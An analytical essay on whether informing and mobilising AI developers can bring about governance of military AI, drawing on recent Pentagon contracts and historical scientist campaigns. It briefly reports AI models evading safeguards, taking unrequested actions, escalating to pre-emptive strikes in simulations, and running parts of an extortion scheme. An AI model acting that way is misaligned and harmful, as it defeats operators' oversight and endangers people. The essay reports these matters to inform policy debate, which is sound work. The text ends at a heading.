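# Engaging AI developers on military and safety risks as a route to governance

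## AI developers, military AI and the meaning of governance

Developer engagement is a strategy for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters, who include arms-control campaigners, research institutes and some diplomats, inform the people who build AI about its military and safety risks, and encourage those who already know the risks to act. They expect these developers to restrain their employers and help bring about regulation. The strategy includes university courses, professional codes, petitions, resignations and public warnings. *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes one of the office's programmes, which starts from the finding that people who work on civilian AI are too often unaware of how others might misuse it. Whether the strategy works depends a good deal on how one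 defines success and on how much armed forces need these developers.

### Who the developers are, and why armed forces need them

AI developers are the researchers, engineers and managers who design, train and deploy AI systems. Most of them work in civilian companies and universities. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) uses a broader term, the "civilian AI community", which also includes organisations and civil society. The narrower term suits a question about what people do at work. It excludes the soldiers who operate the systems and the large workforce that labels training data.

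These civilians matter to war because of how armed forces now buy technology. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the US case from the Second World War, when government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the end of the 1970s, the government outsourced more and more technology development and let its own capacity to build and maintain systems decline. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) continues this pattern with AI. It mostly rents access to commercial models, so it has limited means of overseeing them.

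There are also reasons particular to AI. Sensors and intelligence systems collect far more data than analysts can read, and software firms work much faster than arms makers. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) contrasts the F-35 fighter, which began as a concept in the mid-1990s and reached the US Air Force in 2011, with AI products whose makers measure development in weeks or months. The companies that stand to win the contracts have promoted this urgency heavily, and some of it is a sales pitch. But rivalry between the United States and China, and the drone war in Ukraine, would push armed forces the same way even without lobbying.

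Militaries increasingly buy general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which a company trains once and customers use for many different tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. More than 400 pages of documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from "warfighting" to logistics (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would put their AI on classified networks. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal for commercial chatbots, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

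It can be unclear whether an engineer is taking part in military work. Someone who improves a general-purpose model may never see a military project, but the improvement can reach a military customer with the next update.

The military's dependence on AI developers gives them some leverage, though probably less than it seems. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic early in 2026 over limits on the use of Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to have all classified work off the company's models by October. Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, still could not tell whether it had found an adequate replacement. One company's refusal can therefore cause the military months of trouble, but with eight other suppliers under contract, it is much harder to see how it could do more than that.

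### Military AI, autonomous weapons and dual-use

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to selecting and attacking targets. Goussac and Boulanin use a narrower definition that covers only the planning, preparation and conduct of operations. They exclude logistics, health services and personnel management because operational uses raise problems under international law that most office uses do not. The wide definition is more useful for studying developers, since one company often supplies AI for both operational and office uses. But under that definition, readers learn very little from hearing that a firm works on military AI unless they also know what the AI is used for.

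The Maven Smart System, a command and control platform from the data company Palantir, is clearly a military use. It turns data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations, and Toh and Mullins write that it has facilitated strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. An algorithm that picks posts for a social media feed is clearly civilian. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that joined GenAI.mil in August 2026, falls between the two. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Some of this is routine paperwork, but armies depend on logistics, and "planning" could cover many activities.

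An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The UN expert group's provisional characterisation, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called this characterisation "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Neither definition covers a system that recommends a target to an officer who then decides, even if the officer takes only seconds. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave much of today's military AI untouched, including the kind that now uses general-purpose models.

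Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. Export-control officials still use it to mean "civilian and military". In wider debates it also covers any harmful use that the makers did not intend, such as cyberattacks or political manipulation. The makers' intentions can do little to prevent military use. For example, DJI, the market leader in commercial drones, has said it unequivocally opposes weaponising its products, but combatants in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale. A company that rents out an AI model through its own servers can at least cut a customer off, an option that DJI lacks once it has sold a drone.

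### Military risks and safety risks

Military risks come from what armed forces and security agencies do with AI, and they can arise even when a system works as its makers intended. One is loss of human control over force, either because machines select the targets or because officers approve recommendations faster than they can check them. Another is escalation, and Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, points to research in which models acting as military decision-makers tended towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes under time pressure. Civilian harm is a risk wherever AI helps to choose targets or estimate how many bystanders a strike will kill. Mass surveillance is also a risk, because a model that can read and connect personal records in bulk removes the shortage of analysts that used to limit it.

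Safety risks come from the model itself or from whoever gets hold of it, in civilian life as much as in war.

- **Misuse.** Boulanin and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which criminals used Claude to run parts of an extortion scheme. Claude chose which data to steal and set the ransoms.
- **Accidents.** Systems that learn from data are often opaque, and they fail in ways their developers do not predict. The result may be a nonsensical answer or a fatal car crash.
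- **Models acting against their operators' wishes**, for instance by evading safeguards or taking actions that nobody asked for. In its extreme form, a superintelligent system that escapes human control, this risk divides the field. Boulanin and colleagues report that many AI experts find it highly implausible, while Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology, has warned that it is becoming more plausible. The milder forms do not require superintelligence.

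A developer can care about the military risks of AI but not the safety risks, or the reverse. One engineer may not want to work on targeting software, however reliable it is, while another may support the armed forces and object only to selling them software that does not work.

The two kinds of risk meet when an unreliable model runs inside a closed military network. The May 2026 agreements cover networks for secret data and, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains, for the most highly classified systems. Suppose a model there summarises intelligence for a targeting team and sometimes invents a detail. This ordinary safety failure becomes a military one, and the buyer may not catch it. Goussac and Boulanin explain that engineers struggle to apply formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, to machine learning, so they rely on simulations and trials, which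 reveal only some of the ways a system can fail. The outside researchers who find faults in public chatbots presumably cannot access a classified one, so few people are in a position to notice the failure.

Developers train models to refuse some requests to guard against misuse, but a commander may see a refusal in the middle of an operation as a malfunction. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, went further in a January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman, 2026). Alignment here means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth was accepting a safety risk to reduce the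 military risk of falling behind an enemy.

Some legislators want more information before making that trade. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions" by their models. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and seven days to report worrying behaviour once they judged it material.

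### Governance and regulation

Governance covers all the ways people steer the development and use of a technology, including laws, company principles, professional codes, technical standards and the conditions buyers attach to purchases. Regulation is the part of governance made up of rules that a public authority makes and can enforce on everyone they cover. Developers can take part in governance through their own work, without waiting for a legislature or an agency to regulate.

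Contracts set many of the rules for US military AI that one might expect to find in statutes. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it inadequate. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and outsiders may never see it. In practice, its limits hold only as far as the vendor's technical controls still work once the model is running on someone else's system. The argument for using procurement is that it comes early. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) notes that legal reviews assess whether armed forces may use a weapon, while purchasing conditions can influence how engineers design it.

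Governance of this sort need not mean more restraint, and it can also run against what concerned developers want. Hegseth's memo required new AI contracts to include "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any purpose it considers legal. Congress passed no law on this, but the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observes.

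### Four levels of effect

The claimed effects of engaging developers differ greatly in how long they last and who can undo them. They fall into four levels.

1. **Changed opinion.** Developers learn something, change their minds, or state in public what they already thought. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to reject a classified Pentagon deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the company amended its contract to extend Gemini to classified networks on the day they delivered it. The letter is evidence of opinion and, so far as anyone can tell, of nothing more.
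2. **Changed company decision.** A company declines work, leaves it, or adopts a principle. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, which Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) linked to an internal ethics review. The company can reverse such a decision by itself.
3. **Changed contract term.** In March 2026 OpenAI added a clause to its Pentagon agreement against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash that included an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees. She also doubts its strength, since the government interprets the laws to which the clause refers, and any remedy for the company would come months or years after the disputed use.
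4. **Binding rule.** This means a law, a treaty, or a contract term that someone can actually enforce. Laws are the most durable of these within a country: an essay in Lawfare argues that only legislation creates constraints that outlast a change of AI supplier or of president. For autonomous weapons there is still no treaty. UN talks among 128 countries ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked it, and will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reported.

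The levels are ordered by durability rather than importance. A company that withdraws a dangerous system during a war may do more good than a vague statute. An effect can also skip levels, since a legislator may listen to worried engineers whose employer has ignored them.

### The counterfactual problem

A change that follows a protest may not be a result of it. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. Earlier that year its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google said it could not be sure that JEDI would fit its AI Principles, the rules it had written for itself. It also said that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications, and Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unhappy that the Pentagon meant to give the whole contract to one bidder. Those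 two problems might have led Google to withdraw even without the protest, and it is impossible to observe what it would have done in that case.

Dates and internal records can narrow the uncertainty about causes. The Google letter of April 2026 cannot explain the company's exit from the drone contest in February, though press coverage conflated the two. Google officially attributed that exit to a lack of resources, and only the documents that Bloomberg saw pointed to the ethics review. Even these documents do not show whether the reviewers were responding to staff pressure, the company's own rules or fear of bad publicity.

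When Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir quickly took over the work. This is supplier substitution, where a government gets from one company what another has refused to provide. A protest can therefore cause a company to leave a project and still leave the armed forces with much the same system they would have had anyway.

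## The argument from informed developers to regulation, and the record of earlier scientists

The case for engaging developers depends on five premises, and each one faces an objection that supporters have to answer.

1. AI developers know too little about the military and safety risks of their work. Against this, many of them know a good deal and took the job anyway, and surveys of AI researchers have found that worry about serious harm is already common.
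2. Developers who learn more will act differently. But an engineer can learn exactly what a targeting system does and decide that the country needs it. Another may disapprove and still have a mortgage to pay.
3. Employers have to listen to them. This is true only while technical staff are hard to replace, and a company can often just wait for the objectors to leave.
4. The limits that employers adopt will hold, and governments will not get round them. Companies can drop their own principles once these become expensive, and a government can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in 2026.
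5. Those limits, or what developers tell legislators, will lead to binding rules. Governments regulate for reasons of their own, though, and a voluntary limit can make a law look unnecessary.

If each of the argument's five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not independent, since a public disaster would make several of them more likely at once, and developers can achieve something useful without securing a law. Still, the conclusion may be unlikely even if each premise is plausible.

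Developers can also bypass their employers and go straight to legislators, ministers or diplomats, so that it no longer matters whether the company listens or whether its limits hold. Developers only need to know the risks and act on them, and governments need to respond. If each of these three steps has the same 80% chance as before, all three happen about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The main objection to this route is that politicians choose which experts to hear, and they can nearly always find one who agrees with them. Secrecy is another problem, because an engineer with a security clearance or a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to tell legislators what they most need to know.

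### Why a government might listen to experts

In the *Introduction* to a special issue of the political science journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Engineers who agree about how a system works but want opposite policies would therefore not be an epistemic community.

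The mechanism starts when officials face a problem they do not understand, such as how to avoid nuclear war or what is happening to the ozone layer, and so cannot tell what their own country's interests are. They ask specialists, who pass on their broader view of the world along with their advice. If the specialists gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can become routine and survive changes in the balance of power. Haas argued that experts affect the form of the policies that states choose, but that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on power. The theory also implies that a government that feels sure of what it wants has little reason to ask them.

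The experts need not agree about everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American specialists who developed nuclear arms control were several factions with common rivals. AI developers who disagree about superintelligence could presumably still unite around something narrower, such as human control over nuclear launch. The evidence for the theory is a bigger problem. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised the research for concentrating on scientists and on single cases. Researchers tend to pick cases where something happened, which makes experts look more powerful than they usually are.

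Maas (2019), in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military AI?*, applied the theory to AI using nuclear weapons as a comparison and drew three lessons. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon when institutions adopt them. Organised communities of experts can catalyse arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce even when everyone does their job, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The first two lessons support the strategy of engaging developers. The third is a reason for concern, because developers who secure a promise of human control may achieve less than they expect.

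### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard model for the longer route, through employers, comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps them from leaving at once, which allows time for voice to work.

A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people inside to complain. Those who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman's example was US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their superiors came to treat them as resident dissenters whose objections they could predict and ignore. An AI developer who resigns over a military contract gets attention once and permanently loses access. Threatening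 to resign is probably more effective than resigning, at least if colleagues seem ready to follow.

### Belfield's account of the AI community's power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the best-known analysis of the subject, reviewed campaigns by researchers, engineers, academics and activists between 2013 and 2019. Some had quick results. In April 2018, for example, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. Belfield attributed the community's successes to its coherent shared culture and the scarcity of people with its skills.

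The shared culture helps with persuading governments. Belfield took from Cross five conditions under which experts tend to succeed:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- the issue suits technical evidence, and the experts' goals fit existing norms;
- they act early, or while technocrats are still handling the matter;
- they are credible, and more united than their rivals.

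He judged that AI experts met most of these conditions. One gap was that there would be no data on the humanitarian harm from autonomous weapons until armed forces deployed them.

The scarcity of AI workers helps them persuade employers, because a company that cannot find replacements loses more from a dispute. In 2018, newcomers to the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Belfield thought Google was more exposed than Palantir because Google depends on the public using its products. AI workers also seemed highly committed. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Low union membership and non-disclosure agreements weakened AI workers' position.

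Belfield cautiously predicted that experts would keep their access, but that the issue would become less novel and more political, leaving less opportunity for influence. He left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would stay united. He also warned that the network in favour of working with the military might turn out to be the more cohesive one. Eight companies were under contract for classified networks by May 2026. These contracts seem to support his warning more than the hope that activism had lastingly complicated relations between the Pentagon and technology firms.

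An appendix to the same paper treats employees as "veto players", people who must agree before the status quo can change. This assumes that nobody can replace a player who refuses, but a government sometimes can, as Palantir's takeover of Project Maven shows.

### Nuclear physicists in 1945 and 1946

In June 1945 a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck urged the US secretary of war to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on Japan. Its members were scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the US bomb project, and knew as much about the weapon as almost anyone. Yet they wrote in *The "Franck Report"* (1945) that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy.

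The scientists' report did not change the decision to use the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether the secretary, Henry Stimson, ever saw it, and his advisers on the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped to write the report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The committee also had a scientific panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. According to the museum's history of Leo Szilard's later petition, the panel rejected the idea of a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The petition did not change the decision either.

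The scientists on both sides were extremely well informed, yet those with access to the decision disagreed with those without it. This disagreement is hard to explain if ignorance is the main obstacle.

Scientists did better after the war, when Congress was deciding and they could speak in public. Veterans of the bomb project campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission instead. Historians usually give the scientists a good share of the credit. But while the law established who would control the weapons, it did not limit their number, and the commission went on to produce thousands.

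### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The strongest precedent for expert influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists came to believe that these defences were dangerous for two non-obvious reasons. First, the cheapest response to a missile defence is to build more missiles, so the arms race would speed up. Second, a defence works better against retaliation from a damaged enemy than against a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

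They took this argument to Soviet colleagues through the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in talks in 1964 they proposed a treaty to limit the systems. The two governments signed one in 1972 that restricted each side to two defended sites. They reduced this to one in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

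Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and a smaller US-Soviet study group, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, with helping to radically change Moscow's position. He thinks they succeeded because they raised the subject at the right moment, built lasting networks and looked for interests both sides shared. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the fullest study of the Soviet side, also finds that the scientists mattered, though many observers thought such movements had negligible influence.

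In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani checks each step of Evangelista's argument and finds weaker evidence for the steps closer to the Soviet leadership. American scientists very probably changed the minds of some Soviet scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. These scientists had access to the Soviet leaders, but there is little direct evidence that they used it to argue against ABMs. The leaders also wanted an arms control agreement for its own sake, and they may have concluded that the defences would not work. Rani gives roughly even odds that they would have agreed to limits without the scientists' argument.

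An even chance that the experts were necessary to a major treaty is impressive, but the circumstances were favourable. Adler stresses that the American government selected the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, which suggests that it could have selected others. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that states often use such negotiations to pursue a competitive advantage. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Missile defence was expensive and might well have failed, so giving it up was a relatively small sacrifice, whereas armed forces expect much more from AI.

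Scientists used the shorter route again in the 1980s. In July 1986 American and Soviet seismologists began setting up stations around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, to show that outsiders could verify a halt to testing. According to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the House of Representatives voted that August for a moratorium on US tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union reciprocated, but the Senate took six more years to find enough support. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. All three men took part in these efforts, so they are not neutral judges. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, which must have made the vote easier.

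### The pledge against Star Wars

The closest precedent for a developers' boycott is the campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's 1983 plan for a space-based missile shield, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They argued that taking the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the signatories included 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments.

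The boycott did not sway the Pentagon. Its SDI office told the newspaper that it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. On those figures, money would have gone unspent only if the boycott had removed more than 90% of applicants. The office's chief scientist also said that most signatories worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in saying so, but very little SDI research was basic science, so university physicists could not have stopped it.

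Staff at government and industrial laboratories were closer to the work and had the most leverage over SDI, but for them a pledge could amount to a promise to resign. They wrote to Congress instead, as Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explains. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) made the mildest demand, asking legislators to limit the programme to exploratory research.

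The same issue of Physics Today carried a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, which the Union of Concerned Scientists had commissioned. Physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. This somewhat supports the idea that knowledge affects opinion, although physicists who already opposed SDI may have read more about it. But the physicists also favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, so many of them opposed the weapon but accepted early research on it.

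Congress did cut the SDI budget request for fiscal 1987, granting $3.5 billion. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, puts the request at $4.8 billion and Physics Today puts it at $5.35 billion, so the cut was between 27% and 35%. But the programme had begun in 1984 with about $1 billion of inherited projects, so Congress had only slowed its growth.

Accounts differ on how much of this was the scientists' doing. Kogut, an organiser of the pledge, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. Scribner gives a broader explanation, that legislators had noticed SDI's declining technical credibility and were angry that the administration had reinterpreted the ABM treaty. Budgets were also tight. Technical studies probably did more than the pledge to damage SDI's credibility, though the most damaging one arrived after the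 1987 cut. That study, by an American Physical Society group in April 1987, concluded that beam weapons needed to improve by factors of 100 to more than a million, according to excerpts in The Scientist's *APS: Star Wars 'A Decade or More Away'*.

The boycott also had critics among people who shared its aims. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about SDI but urged extreme caution about restraining university research. Opponents also faced a threat of retaliation, as Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.

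### Life scientists

Biologists have tried both self-restraint and awareness-raising, and self-restraint came close to regulation. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Members of Congress also proposed laws, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

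Asilomar led to enforceable rules in 16 months, because one public agency paid for much of the research and could attach conditions. The rules did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Admirers regard the meeting as a model of scientists acting before anyone came to harm, but the historian Susan Wright has argued that the organisers kept control of the question by narrowing it to laboratory safety. They left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same period, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to such weapons, although it had joined the 1972 treaty banning them.

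Talking to people in power had already given scientists more influence over the weapons themselves. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued against biological weapons to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague, before President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Historians give Meselson some of the credit, but they also point out that officials doubted the weapons' military value, which again made them easier to give up.

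The awareness seminars run by Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert are the nearest equivalent in biology to today's courses for AI developers. From the mid-2000s, the two British academics met life scientists in more than a dozen countries to discuss how research could be misused. They found little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat, thought their own field contributed to it, or knew the Biological Weapons Convention. The seminars are good evidence that experts can be ignorant of the risks in their own work, but much weaker evidence that telling them changes anything. Governments responded by encouraging education and codes of conduct at meetings of the convention, but they did not make either compulsory under it.

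The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 continued this approach. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed ten principles for codes of conduct, on matters such as training, the management of research and the publication of results. Chinese and American institutions managed to agree on them despite poor relations between their governments at the time. The principles remain voluntary, and the treaty's 2022 review conference did not endorse them. It is difficult to tell whether the seminars or the guidelines have prevented any misuse, since the treaty has no inspectors and a project that a worried scientist quietly dropped would leave little trace.

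### What is different about AI

Most AI developers work for private companies, whereas the bomb physicists of 1945 worked for the government that was going to use the bomb, and SDI's academic opponents risked little more than their grants. This gives AI developers some advantages, because they can move to a competitor and their employers often have customers to lose. A company with a large civilian business can also refuse a military contract more easily. But public agencies don't fund most frontier research, so governments can't easily impose rules through grant conditions, as happened after Asilomar.

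AI products are also general-purpose, and CNAS compares the technology to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A physicist who signed the SDI pledge could refuse SDI funding, but the developer of a general model has no separate military grant to turn down. The developer can only stop working on the model or rely on the company's limits on its use. Because the technology is general-purpose, governments are also unlikely to ban it, and any binding rule will have to cover particular uses.

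A trained model is a set of files that can be copied quickly, whereas building a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants. Once someone steals or publishes a model, its makers can no longer affect its use by refusing to cooperate. Arms control has also been slow. Eight years passed between the 1964 talks on missile defence and the 1972 treaty limiting it, and a military AI product can go through many versions in that time.

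Verification may be the most serious difference. Satellites could observe the large radars and launch sites that the ABM treaty limited, and seismometers could detect underground explosions. Von Hippel and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which a helicopter picked up neutrons from the warheads on a Soviet cruiser from 70 metres away. Autonomy in a weapon depends largely on software. Two drones can look identical when only one of them selects its own targets, and an update can give the other that ability after the inspectors have left. AI developers do not yet have a working inspection method for autonomous weapons comparable to the one that seismologists could show Congress in 1986.

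## Awareness: what developers know, what they believe and what teaching changes

Campaigners who want to inform AI developers often treat knowing about a risk, disapproving of a use and being ready to act as the same thing. Suppose a robotics researcher writes an algorithm that coordinates a swarm of drones. She may not know that an army could use it, she may know and not object, or she may object strongly but still put the code online because she needs the publication. A lesson about military misuse can make her aware of the risk and might change her opinion, but it doesn't remove her need to publish.

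### The SIPRI–UN programme

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and UNODA began a programme for civilian AI developers in early 2023, with about €1.78 million from the EU for three years. The project document, the Council of the European Union's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), mentions that developers lacked awareness and that some were hesitant to join discussions about arms control. Under the *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), the programme was not meant to establish "any new standards, principles or regulation", so its organisers could teach developers to be careful but had no mandate to campaign for a law.

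Boulanin and colleagues, who ran the programme, held seven dialogues among experts from different fields, two public panels, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with professors. They consulted companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

The student workshops were small. According to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), 24 people attended in Malmö in November 2023, 18 in Tallinn in February 2024 and 18 in Lisbon in June 2024. Later workshops took place in Brussels and New York. Over two days, the students heard about misuse and international governance, wrote their own risk assessments, and played through scenarios in red and blue teams. In such exercises, the red team looks for ways to abuse a technology and the blue team tries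 to stop them.

Sixty students in three cities are a tiny share of those entering the field, so the organisers also tried to equip their teachers. In July 2025 they published the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which explains how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the risk of misuse and includes activities that professors can run in technical classes. The EU later extended the programme to 31 March 2026 at no extra cost. One reason, according to *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025), was that participants from the Global South were finding it harder to get visas.

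### What the organisers found

In a November 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues see clear evidence that the civilian AI community has become more aware of security risks. Five years earlier, most discussion of "responsible AI" was about social harms such as discriminatory algorithms, and many people assumed that only military AI could threaten peace. Generative AI, open letters from prominent researchers, fears about the 2024 elections, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza helped change this. The major companies now publish safety frameworks that treat misuse as a priority, and Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when one of its robot dogs has been armed or is near gunfire.

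Students and small firms knew much less. Their understanding was "superficial and uneven", and they often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security. Doctoral students said it took a lot of imagination to see how theoretical research could cause harm. Small firms said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and asked for checklists and simple ways of screening customers. The organisers call their evidence on both groups anecdotal, which is fair because it comes from workshops and interviews rather than a representative sample.

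If this picture is right, the premise that developers know too little is most true of students and small firms, and least true of the large companies that supply general-purpose models to armed forces. This is a problem for the strategy, because staff at the large companies have most of the leverage. But a safety framework shows what a company's specialists know, and engineers on other teams may never have read it.

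Greater awareness also did not make the industry more reluctant to do military work. Boulanin and colleagues write that over the same five years OpenAI, Google and Meta lost their reluctance about military contracts. Some European governments also worried less about civilian products becoming weapons after Ukraine defended itself with modified commercial technology, and Germany began to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some universities out of military research.

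Technical degrees rarely cover the military and safety risks of AI. The organisers name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as exceptions that have made some effort. Professors have limited room to add material because some governments set the curriculum and most courses are already full.

The incentives after graduation are probably a bigger obstacle than the curriculum. Academics advance by publishing, and a researcher who spends a month assessing possible misuse gets no credit for it. Many large universities have review boards that can advise on misuse and export controls, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior ones in particular often don't, even when they have a duty to. Boulanin and colleagues suggest making responsible practice a criterion for promotion. They also point out that researchers can be cautious and still publish. The researchers who showed that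 an AI drug-discovery system could design toxic molecules published the general logic of their experiment and left out the details.

The organisers' most important conclusion is that self-governance will not be enough, because they see a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them test their models thoroughly, but a company that does so alone gives its competitors time to release first. Informing developers does not remove that incentive, so governments need to set minimum standards for everyone. The 2022 project document had presented responsible innovation as "a self-governance mechanism". The organisers' conclusion is more credible because it implies limits to their own approach.

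### What the programme did not measure

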